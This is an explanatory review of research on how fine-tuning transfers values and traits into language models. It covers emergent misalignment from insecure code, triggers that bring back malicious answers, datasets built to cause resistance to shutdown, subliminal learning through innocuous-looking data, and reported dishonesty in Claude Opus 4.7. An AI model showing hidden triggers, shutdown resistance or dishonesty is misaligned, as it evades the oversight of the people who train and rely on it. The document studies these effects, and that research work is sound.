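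The human-written text didn't reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training Gemma 3 on these gave a misalignment rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. Incoherence in the model with the 10.4% rate was below 10%. The content of the pages therefore mattered, but only after GPT-4o-mini had turned it into questions and answers.

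This is evidence against the simplest latent-author account, under which a thousand pages of menacing prose should reveal as much about their author as a thousand menacing answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mainly attach an existing persona to the role of assistant, rather than create a new one. Text that reads like an assistant's answer would do this more efficiently than a web page. If they are right, fine-tuning an assistant on a scholar's raw papers could change the assistant's views less than training it on questions and answers made from those papers.

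This evidence is limited because the web pages came from many authors, so they lacked the consistency of one person's work, and because the researchers measured malice rather than opinions. Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which documents alone changed how a model behaved. After training on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German, the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. But those documents described the assistant directly, which a bioethics paper doesn't do.

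### General political neurons

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), is the study of a model's internals closest to the economics experiment. They used the partisan answers on six topics from the earlier study by Kai Chen, He and colleagues. For each topic, they fine-tuned one copy of a model to lean left and another to lean right. They then ran both copies on the same text and measured how much each neuron's response differed between them. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

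The researchers kept the neurons with the largest differences, about 5% of the total. They called the ones that passed the threshold on all six topics general political neurons, and these made up 4.35% of all neurons. The rest were specific to particular topics. But the measure doesn't adjust for how strongly a neuron usually responds, so a neuron that is always very active could pass the threshold on every topic without having much to do with politics.

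Two interventions tested what the neurons do. In the first, the researchers recorded the general neurons' activity in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted that activity into the original as it wrote. This moved its answers to the right on all topics. Inserting the activity of topic-specific neurons mostly affected answers on their own topic.

In the second experiment, the researchers froze the general neurons' weights during right-leaning fine-tuning to test whether the slant would still spread. They report that freezing reduced the spread by 20% on average, but their figures for Llama 3.1 8B suggest a somewhat larger effect. Averaged over the six training topics, the error that measures unwanted shifts fell from 0.63 to 0.42. The 20% seems to be the absolute drop of 0.21, which is a third of the original error. Freezing the same number of random neurons didn't help (the error was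 0.69). The reduction varied widely by training topic, from about half for crime to 8% for science.

So about two-thirds of the spread remained. The general neurons may be only one of several routes by which a slant spreads. Or they may still have carried much of the spread, because freezing a neuron's own weights doesn't stop training from changing the signals it receives from earlier layers.

A model could use the same neurons across topics because it has inferred an author or because it has a general left–right scale. Views that don't fit neatly on that scale help distinguish the two explanations. When reading their models' answers, Graham and colleagues noticed that the right-leaning economics model would engage with claims about race and intelligence in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories. A model trained on pseudoscience about food accepted challenges to mainstream opinion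 from either side. The classical snob's mixed results don't fit a single scale either. These patterns look more like characters than positions on a scale, but most of them are the researchers' impressions from reading samples, not counts.

### Why the general change may be easier to learn

Even if a conservative persona exists in the model, training could in principle have changed only the economics answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that the broad, persona-level change is easier for the model to learn.

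A small invented example shows why this might be so. Suppose two internal signals affect whether GPT-4.1 gives a right-leaning answer. One is active on every question that invites an opinion, and the other is active only on questions about economics. The model's score for the right-leaning answer is

s = a × (opinion signal) + b × (economics signal)

The weight on the opinion signal, a, and the weight on the economics signal, b, both start at zero, and fitting the training answers requires a score of 2. Every training question is about economics, so both signals equal 1 and each update changes a and b by the same amount. Training ends with a = 1 and b = 1. On a question about prisons, only the opinion signal is active, so the score is 1, half of the shift on economics. A stronger opinion signal increases this spread. If it equals 2 instead of 1, a grows twice as fast as b, and 80% of the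 shift carries over to prisons.

A solution with a = 0 and b = 2 would fit the data equally well and wouldn't spread to other subjects, but nothing in the training set pushes the model towards it. Adding balanced answers about prisons would do so, because they penalise any nonzero value of a. This is another possible reason why mixing in other material weakens the effect, and it doesn't rely on treating that material as evidence about an author.

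In this example, the model doesn't infer anything about who wrote the texts. The shift requires only a signal that already applied across many subjects. The latent-author account also explains why such a signal would exist and which opinions it would connect.

Some indirect evidence suggests that broad change is hard to avoid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned a narrow task equally well but was less misaligned elsewhere. They found no strong example, though one may exist outside the schedules they tried. They could also predict how misaligned a model's answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning from its activations on the test questions beforehand. The spread therefore seems to follow structure already in the model, but we would expect that under most of the competing explanations.

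### Loss of earlier assistant training

Developers train assistants to decline harmful requests and, often, to be even-handed about politics. Further fine-tuning can undo some of this training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on even small amounts of harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse, and treats this as distinct from emergent misalignment. One rival account holds that narrow texts teach the model little about values and mainly undo its earlier training, exposing whatever tendencies it acquired in pretraining.

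Left-leaning and right-leaning economics texts moved GPT-4.1 in opposite directions, which would not be expected if training only removed the restraint learned in safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation more directly with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Training it on incorrect advice made it about as broadly misaligned as a safety-trained version.

Weakened safety training could still explain some of the most extreme answers. Graham and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning exceeded that of prompting by the most on outputs that safety training would normally suppress. They also found that putting examples of insecure code in a prompt didn't make the model broadly malicious, although fine-tuning on such code does. The texts may supply the slant, while weakened safety training lets the model express more of it. In that case, the balanced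 economics model's safety training would have weakened somewhat too, but the model gave no extreme answers to the open questions about social groups because it had no slant to express.

Running the economics experiment on a model without safety training would help separate the two effects. If five examples in a prompt then shifted the model's views on unrelated subjects as widely as fine-tuning on 200 examples, safety training had probably limited the effect of prompting in the original experiment.

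### Word association

The model may connect words rather than opinions. The best evidence for this is that GPT-4.1 showed a stronger preference for right turns after training on right-leaning economics, an effect that Graham and colleagues suggest may be shallow. But the training answers argue about taxes and regulation, not about the word "right". To link them to right turns, the model presumably has to connect the arguments with the name of the political side that makes them, so even this verbal link involves something close to a political category.

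Word association is a weaker explanation for the experiments that kept the wording of the answers nearly constant. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, the code in the answers stays essentially the same, yet the broad misalignment disappears. Word association also doesn't easily explain the results for the reward-trained version of o3-mini, which had no sample answers to learn associations from.

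Other experiments suggest that a model can pick up a trait from text that has no meaningful connection to that trait for a human reader. In research on subliminal learning, which Ye and colleagues summarise, a model with a hidden preference, such as a favourite animal, generated sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the preference, although nobody could infer it from reading them. Language models also wrote the economics and music answers, so some of the answers' influence could in principle have come from statistical traces of the model that wrote them. Left-leaning and right-leaning answers produced opposite shifts, so such traces are unlikely to have been the main cause, unless asking a model to write from one side also leaves a trace of that side in its prose.

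### Damage from narrow training

The remaining possibility is that training on a long series of similar examples damages a model, whatever they contain. Terry's two sports-team models seem to fit this explanation, since both became erratic. The web pages in Vetter and colleagues' experiment also made models incoherent much more readily than malicious.

General damage from training should also appear in a matched control, but in the better-controlled experiments it mostly doesn't. Training GPT-4o on correct advice in a single field didn't make it misaligned. Training on balanced economics moved GPT-4.1 only about a quarter as far as training on right-leaning economics did. Nearly all the models that Graham and colleagues trained also stayed within one percentage point of the original on a test of school mathematics. The exception was the model trained on pseudoscience about food, which lost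 16 points. It also gave extreme answers to 69% of the open questions about social groups, more than any of the political models. For that model, it is hard to separate the effects of an acquired outlook from those of general damage.

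## What makes the transfer stronger or weaker?

Someone who fine-tunes a model on a body of writing chooses the texts, the form in which they are presented, and the training that follows, but can't change the associations the model learned in pretraining. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these choices much better than others.

### How the texts are worded

In July 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small research organisation, described an attempt to isolate the effect of wording. It made 1,000 pairs of passages about animal welfare, each about 140 characters long. The two passages in a pair described the same situation and were meant to differ in only one of ten features, such as moral vocabulary, hedging or first-person narration. One pair was about animals trapped in ventilation shafts. The passage with moral vocabulary described a duty to free them and neglect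 as a form of cruelty, while the other referred to a protocol and the risk of contamination.

For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on the 100 passages with the feature and separately on the 100 without it. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which produced 200 models in total. They tested the models on 50 questions, each with two prepared answers in similar vocabulary. One answer sided with the animals, and the other acknowledged the harm but put something else first, such as cost. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two answers.

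Passages with moral vocabulary, narrative, severe harm or events set in the present made both models more favourable to the animals than the matching passages did. Emotion words, evaluative adjectives and expressions of certainty did the same in Llama, but their effects in Mistral weren't statistically reliable. Hedging and concrete sensory detail made both models less favourable. First-person narration made no reliable difference.

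These results compare fine-tuned models with one another. Before fine-tuning, Llama preferred the pro-animal answer to 77% of the questions, and only three features raised that share. In most cases, the favourable wording only limited the decline. Mistral started at 59%, so it had more room to rise.

The experiment has serious limits. Both models are small, and each fine-tuning set had only about 14,000 characters, all on animal welfare. The pro-animal answers in the test also tended to be flat statements, while the others tended to make a concession and then a "but". A model trained on hedged prose might favour answers with a concession, whatever they said about animals. The write-up is a forum post that the forum automatically rejected under a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited, though the rejection isn't evidence against the data.

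The moral-vocabulary passages also differed in more than wording. "There is a moral duty" states a position that "there is a protocol" doesn't, so the result may only show that models learn positions more readily from texts that state them. The experiment also didn't test whether hedging weakens the transfer of a premise the writer takes for granted. In the published example, the hedge is about whether there is an animal in the shaft at all. A bioethicist who writes that physicians "may have wronged" a patient by telling her sons first is hedging the verdict, but still assumes that the news was hers.

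Wording also seemed to matter in a study with a better control. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to rate statements about one value, such as security or achievement, as unimportant. The control training was the same but used each model's original ratings. The researchers then had the models judge Reddit posts by people who wondered whether they had behaved badly, for example by refusing a friend a large loan. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person who refused.

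The verdicts moved in the expected direction in all three models, by an average of 5.1% in Falcon3 7B, 10.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5% in Qwen3 8B. A neutral verdict earns half credit, so some of the gain could come from models becoming less decisive. Training against conformity failed in all three models, even though it lowered the survey ratings. Nie and colleagues found that statements about taking action transferred more reliably than statements about restraint or deference. But conformity largely involves restraint and deference, so it is hard to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the value.

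### Documents or questions and answers

It is unclear whether a scholar's papers would change a model more as raw documents or as questions and answers. In Vetter and colleagues' experiment, web pages had little effect until GPT-4o-mini rewrote them as questions and answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh got the opposite result with animal welfare. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. Their test, ANIMA, has 26 questions, and a language model judges the answers on points such as whether they offer a less harmful alternative.

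| Ordinary examples seen afterwards | Score after documents (%) | Score after questions and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The two kinds of data behind the large gap in the first row also differed in amount. The documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of training on compassion, while the questions and answers supplied only 0.19 million, because only the answers counted towards the loss. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they can't attribute the gap to the form of the data alone.

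The documents also linked compassion to AI. In a separate experiment, the researchers found that documents with that link made the model noticeably more compassionate than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. A scholar's papers seldom discuss the character of AI assistants, so they are probably closer to the set with the weaker effect. The same was presumably true of most of Vetter and colleagues' web pages, which may help explain why the two studies disagree.

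Brazilek and Tidmarsh make conflicting claims about how long the effect lasts. They list survival through later fine-tuning among their contributions, but they write in the abstract that the advantage disappears after 5,000 ordinary examples. The figures support the abstract, but they don't show that the model simply forgot, because ordinary training also raised the other copy's score by 11 points. A third copy given only the ordinary training would show whether either of the first two had kept anything from its earlier training.

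Later supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions greatly reduced the compassion scores, while later reinforcement learning with a model's ratings did not. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues found similar effects that survived supervised fine-tuning. They suggest the order of training may explain the difference, since Tice and colleagues started from base models and they themselves started from an assistant. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a base model in the experiment that compared the two kinds of later training, so order can't be the whole explanation.

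### Which stage of training sets a model's views

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions as they became assistants. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. The drift for a stance on a topic is

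M = v_end − v_start

where v is the average probability of that stance over the questions on the topic.

Supervised fine-tuning caused large shifts early on. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made it more neutral on immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of the training steps. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, made it more supportive by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the data, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both sets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so this is good evidence that a stance can transfer from data that nobody designed to carry one.

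Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed the models less. But on climate change, two of the three algorithms that Bhatia and colleagues tried raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, more than Alpaca did on immigration. They call the change from preference training minimal, which is too strong for some of their results. They attribute the generally small shifts to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in length or tone. That could also help explain why the PRISM ratings of neutral conversations passed on so little opinion.

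To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained the same Llama model to prefer the supportive answers. On immigration, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 towards support, and a related method called SimPO produced a drift of 0.15. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm often used in RLHF, produced no drift. Weakening its penalty for moving away from the starting model allowed more. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because the model had rarely given such answers before.

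Two other comparisons suggest that supervised fine-tuning has the larger effect. When Nie and colleagues used DPO on pairs built from the same value statements, the average shift in the Reddit verdicts was 1.1% or less in every model, and it went the wrong way in Llama. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the released versions on safety tests. Those tests covered behaviour such as cheating on programming tasks, not opinions, and the team doesn't extend the finding to other model families.

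### How much text, and how large a model

Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI showed early on that very little text can change a large model's behavior. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers, at most 27,200 words in total. Seventy were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten were on subjects GPT-3 had handled badly. One was about what makes a person beautiful, and a professional writer answered that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

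Human raters scored how well each answer matched the intended positions, without knowing which model had produced it. The fine-tuned models scored higher than both the original GPT-3 and control versions trained on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia. Their ratings improved with model size, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On most tests of ability, the largest fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's.

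The control extracts were ordinary prose, while the 80 texts had the same question-and-answer format as the test, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at answering questions carefully. The fine-tuning also introduced unintended biases. The original models' most common descriptions of Jewish people included a slur, which the fine-tuned models replaced with a stereotype about intelligence.

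Larger models don't always shift more. In the wording experiment, Llama 3.2 1B shifted more than Mistral 7B. But those two models came from different developers and had different starting preferences, so the GPT-3 comparison is better evidence about the effect of size. That comparison is also imperfect, because the largest original model produced the most toxic text and so had the most room to improve.

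Researchers have rarely varied the number of passes through the data (epochs) alone. Bhatia and colleagues trained for three epochs, but some of the largest changes came early in the first. Feng and colleagues' partisan models didn't become more extreme with longer training. Repetition may matter more for a set of 80 texts, since a single pass gives the model few updates.

### Later general training

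If a narrow corpus has shifted a model's views, the simplest remedy is to train it further on general assistant data, which doesn't require knowing which views have shifted. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried this on versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They used up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. With the full 10,000, malicious answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared.

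The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the original coding tasks. The model now gave malicious answers 0.41% of the time, compared with zero for GPT-4o before any fine-tuning. The effect was much larger when the two kinds of data were mixed in one training set. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model seemed normal on ordinary questions but gave malicious answers 22% of the time with the Python instruction.

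Nobody seems to have run this test on opinions that a model learns from published writing. If they behave the same way, an assistant trained on bioethics papers and then on general data might sound even-handed in conversation but return to the papers' premises when a user pastes in an abstract. That would be a particular problem for a scholar who uses the model to draft papers.

General training can also weaken traits that the trainer wanted to keep, as it did with compassion in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment. Removing the offending examples before training is more selective, but Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly.

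### Naming the trait during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose a method that leaves the training texts unchanged. The trainer writes a short instruction that makes the model show the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish", and puts it before every training example. After ordinary fine-tuning, the trainer removes the instruction.

The training loss helps explain why this might work. In the earlier bioethics example, the model gave "wrong" a probability of 0.2, but its frequency in the papers was 0.9, so training had to close a gap of 0.7. Suppose an instruction to put the patient's wishes before the family's raises the model's probability to 0.85. The gap is then only 0.05, so training should change the model's general view much less. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction works by making the data less surprising.

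In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to mathematics problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included an instruction about Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each. One of these datasets contained only odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

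The instruction has to describe the trait, though a broad description can be enough. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors gave no protection against the effects of insecure code. When the researchers made the bad behaviour depend on a trigger, an instruction that mentioned a trigger worked much better than one that said only that the model was being trained to have an unusual behaviour. A trainer could perhaps inoculate a model against individualism without listing every individualist premise in a journal, but would first have to suspect that the journal had such premises.

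The model must also follow the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for bad behaviour often failed to produce it, possibly because the models refused, and that some other traits were hard to produce with any prompt. Instructions to adopt a field's assumptions may work more often, since most assistants would probably agree to argue from an ethical or economic viewpoint.

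Inoculation also has side effects. The instruction about Spanish made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning to use capitals. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can keep the trait and show it when given particular prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those answers. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the resulting models rarely or never gave that name. But when that instruction was in the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced the name at a substantial rate.

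### Steering during training

Preventative steering applies the same idea to a model's activations. During fine-tuning, the trainer adds the persona vector for the unwanted trait. The vector already pushes the model towards the trait, so fitting the training data requires less change to the weights in that direction. The trainer removes the vector after fine-tuning.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models they had fine-tuned to flatter users or make things up. Without steering, the models' scores for these traits reached 89 to 100%. The strongest steering lowered the flattery score to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 60% in Qwen2.5 7B and 76% in Qwen2.5 14B. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths.

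Steering against made-up facts had a much larger effect on something else, the models' willingness to carry out harmful requests:

| Model | Made-up facts with strongest steering (%) | Harmful requests carried out, no steering (%) | Harmful requests carried out, strongest steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

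Tang and colleagues suggest that this welcome side effect occurred because the fine-tuning data had weakened the models' refusals and steering partly counteracted that. Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on the same test but fell on another. All these figures come from single training runs.

The trainer needs examples of the trait to compute the vector. Examples of flattery are easy to collect because most people recognise it. To collect examples of the premise that a diagnosis belongs to the patient rather than the family, somebody would first have to notice that the journal's authors share it.

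## Why are transferred values hard to notice?

A trainer can suppress an assumption only after finding it, either by reading the training texts or by testing the trained model. Reading the texts won't reveal the assumption if the trainer shares it, can't foresee how the texts will affect the model, or is looking for a trait that leaves no readable sign in them, and testing won't reveal it if the tests measure something else.

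### Predicting effects from the data

Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a large supply of training data whose effects readers would not expect. They chose eight behaviours to produce, some of them dangerous, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. Others were closer to values, such as favouring academic careers over industry, or siding against humanity with the alien Trisolarans of the Three-Body novels.

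The researchers scored each dataset of about 150 prompts and responses for elicitation, naturalness and surprisingness. Elicitation measures whether training on the data causes the behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, on the dataset and gave it 75 to 96 test prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated how clearly each response showed the behaviour. For naturalness, GPT-5.6 Terra compared pairs of datasets and picked the one that looked more like real data for training an assistant. These comparisons gave each dataset a rating like a chess player's. For surprisingness, three versions of GPT-5.6 read the whole dataset and tried to pick its behaviour from the list of eight. The score is the share of the three that picked the wrong one.

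The researchers generated candidates in four ways. In the first, a language model repeatedly edited short descriptions of datasets, and the researchers kept the descriptions whose datasets scored best. In the second, they trained a model to rewrite ordinary responses and rewarded it when a rewritten example made the behaviour more likely. The other two methods used a model instructed to have the trait. In one, the model answered ordinary prompts, and filters removed any answer that hinted at the trait. In the other, the researchers selected existing answers that the instruction made more probable. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed the final elicitation test.

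One of these datasets consists of everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. The dataset looked as natural as real training data, and all three auditing models picked the wrong behaviour from a list. All three were wrong on 20% of the collection. The task was harder without a list. When Claude Opus 4.8 could propose up to four effects for each dataset, one of them fully matched the target for only 19% of datasets and partly matched it for another 37%.

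In the human study described earlier, 21 people each judged eight datasets. Machine-learning researchers scored 63% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%. After the study, Ye and colleagues found that many of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviours, so they changed the marking to accept any of those behaviours. Under this marking, random guessing would have scored as much as 50%.

The new marking makes the scores hard to interpret. About 67% of the datasets caused resistance to shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. Under the original marking, when only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21%, GPT-5.6 Sol 57% and random guessing 12.5%. The researchers did somewhat better than chance under either marking, and the model did much better than they did. The researchers found natural-looking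 data the hardest to judge. Among equally surprising datasets, they scored 22 points above chance on the least natural and 7 points above it on the most natural.

Ye and colleagues chose the datasets to be surprising, so the 63% figure doesn't measure how well an economist would predict the effects of training on economics papers. All the data was synthetic, and the test behaviours were mostly much cruder than a field's premises.

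The count of 6,575 is also on the high side because it comes from a comparison with the starting model alone. The researchers later found that ordinary training data could push some behaviours past their threshold. A second version of the collection uses a stricter test, in which a dataset must have a clearly larger effect than random samples of ordinary data. When the researchers trained new models on 540 datasets from that version, 66% of the datasets passed the test again.

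### Assumptions that the auditor shares

The participants in that study had no particular attachment to the data they read. But a journal's auditor will often come from the field, because outsiders may struggle to follow the papers, and so she may share the authors' assumptions. Resnik and Hosseini warn that such assumptions are hard even to define, and this warning applies especially to people who hold them.

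A collection of 40 bioethics papers might be evenly split on whether physicians may withhold a grave diagnosis to spare a patient distress, with 20 allowing it in rare cases and 20 rejecting it in all cases. A bioethicist checking the collection for bias would see the even split and approve it. But all 40 papers assume that the information belongs to the patient, and they disagree only about whether her right to it has an exception. None considers whether her family might be entitled to hear first. A search for unfair claims about families would find nothing, because the papers make no claims about what families are owed.

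Training can change how a model treats a question its field has settled while leaving it unchanged on one the field still disputes. Suppose a model is trained on medical ethics papers that follow "Withholding the diagnosis was" with "justified" and "wrong" equally often. If the model already gave the two words equal probability, training keeps them equal. The same papers always follow "The decision belonged to" with "the patient", so if the model gave that continuation a probability of 0.6, training pushes it towards 1. Members of the field are unlikely to check for this change because they no longer argue about who should decide.

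A bioethicist may not notice the change in the model's answers. If someone asks whether a widow should consult her children before selling the family farm, and the model replies that the decision is hers alone, the bioethicist will probably find this sensible. An anthropologist who has studied households that make such decisions together might object at once. But the anthropologist might not notice the premise that fourteen interviews can show how common a practice is, because anthropologists often rely on interviews.

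Nobody seems to have tested this argument by asking insiders and outsiders to audit the same papers. But research on machine learning shows that a field's most successful work can omit whole topics. Birhane and colleagues found no mention of autonomy or justice in 100 highly cited papers. They could report that absence because they read the papers with a list of ethical principles. A reader who recorded only what the papers praised would have had no reason to note either one.

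### Unchanged scores and the lack of a neutral model

Developers usually check a fine-tuned model on tests of general ability, which can miss a large change in values. Graham and colleagues' models shifted politically, but nearly all kept their mathematics scores. A model's political views, such as its opinion of prisons, don't affect its arithmetic.

There is no answer key for a question about what families owe each other, so developers can't check a model's answers for transferred values the way they check its mathematics. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no model can be neutral, because every political topic forces some kind of position and staying out of a dispute can itself favour one side. If so, developers can't use a neutral model as the standard either. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of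 procedure, aim and effect and thought that institutions could not achieve neutrality of effect. Training on a narrow corpus can likewise be neutral in aim but not in effect. For example, a hospital may train an assistant on bioethics papers only to help staff find guidance, and the assistant may still promote individualism.

Measuring transfer requires only the starting model and a matched control, but a nurse using the hospital's assistant has neither. She sees only its answers and has little reason to question them unless one seems odd.

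Some slanted answers will seem normal to the people who receive them. Anthropic's report on its tests of Claude Opus 4.8, the *System Card* (2026), notes that answers to politically contested questions can shift towards the perspective most associated with the language of the request. Someone who asks in Japanese about a disputed island might therefore get an answer that seems normal to many Japanese speakers, and never see the answer to the same question in Korean.

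A test designed to detect bias can mislead a developer who looks only at the main score. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online commentary, discusses a standard test on which the model's bias scores stay close to zero. But on questions that the accompanying text answers, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% to 72% across recent Claude models. When Opus 4.8 gets one wrong, it almost always replies that the answer can't be determined. This is a change in what the model treats as sufficient evidence, and a developer couldn't see it from the bias score alone, though nobody has linked it to a narrow corpus.

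### Traits with no readable sign

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a hidden preference from number sequences, so an auditor reading the training data would see no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and filtered any references to the trait out of the numbers it generated. They then fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers that behaved maliciously also passed on that tendency through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

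*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. One hypothesis is that a model's internal representations link unrelated tokens, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. Training a copy of the model on those numbers would then raise the probability of "owl". A model with different weights may not link the same tokens.

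Gisler and colleagues tested whether a teacher model could pass on a trait by paraphrasing ordinary sentences without changing their meaning. They told the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes magnify things. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower or mentioned the animal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases, and fine-tuned a matched control on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal.

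The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points relative to the control, and its preference for eagles rose by 11.1. Elephants and wolves gained between two and three points, and the result for owls was not statistically reliable. Changing the content to oppose the preference made little difference. When the teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences that insulted them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A second model checked the paraphrases and found very few that softened the insults, but no person checked them, so slight differences in meaning may remain.

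People often use a language model to turn a narrow corpus of publications into training questions and answers. Suppose a trainer tells GPT-4.1 to convert a bioethics journal this way, writing as a committed defender of patient autonomy, then fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the result. That attitude could reach the fine-tuned model through the wording, even if every answer is faithful to its paper. An auditor who compared the answers with the papers would then find nothing wrong, and anyone who later noticed the attitude would probably blame the journal.

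If the writer is the student's own starting model, with no special instruction, it has no attitude that the student lacks, so the risk should be much lower. The experiment's control supports this. After training on an uninstructed teacher's paraphrases of the insults, GPT-4.1 nano chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before, a difference that could easily be chance. A writer from a different model family will have attitudes of its own, but evidence is mixed on whether these can pass between families without a readable sign. A trainer can allow for the writer's influence by using the same model and instructions to prepare the text for the matched control. Any hidden trait should then affect both versions and largely cancel out of the comparison.

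The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on the rank of the low-rank adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32, it named them in 50.4% when the test began with the same default instruction as the training examples, and in 12.9% without that instruction.

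"Artifact" may be too strong a word for the effect as a whole. Nief and colleagues focused on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with that service, and Gisler and colleagues ran their tests on it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that paraphrases passed on a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B, although Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Most of this research concerns favourite animals, and it is unknown whether a moral premise would pass through faithful paraphrases as easily.

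### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile AI agents, and later found that this had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Ye and colleagues describe the training material as a dataset and say Anthropic discovered the problem after releasing the model. Anthropic refers only to training and training environments, and doesn't say when it made the discovery.

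The account appears in the system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, in a passage about Vending-Bench 2, a test run by Andon Labs in which a model manages a simulated retail business. Andon Labs had reported concerning conduct by earlier models but found no clear cases by Opus 4.8. Anthropic explains the difference by saying that it monitors how training environments affect its models' behaviour and that it had removed the business training. It doesn't say how it traced the dishonesty to that training or how large the effect was.

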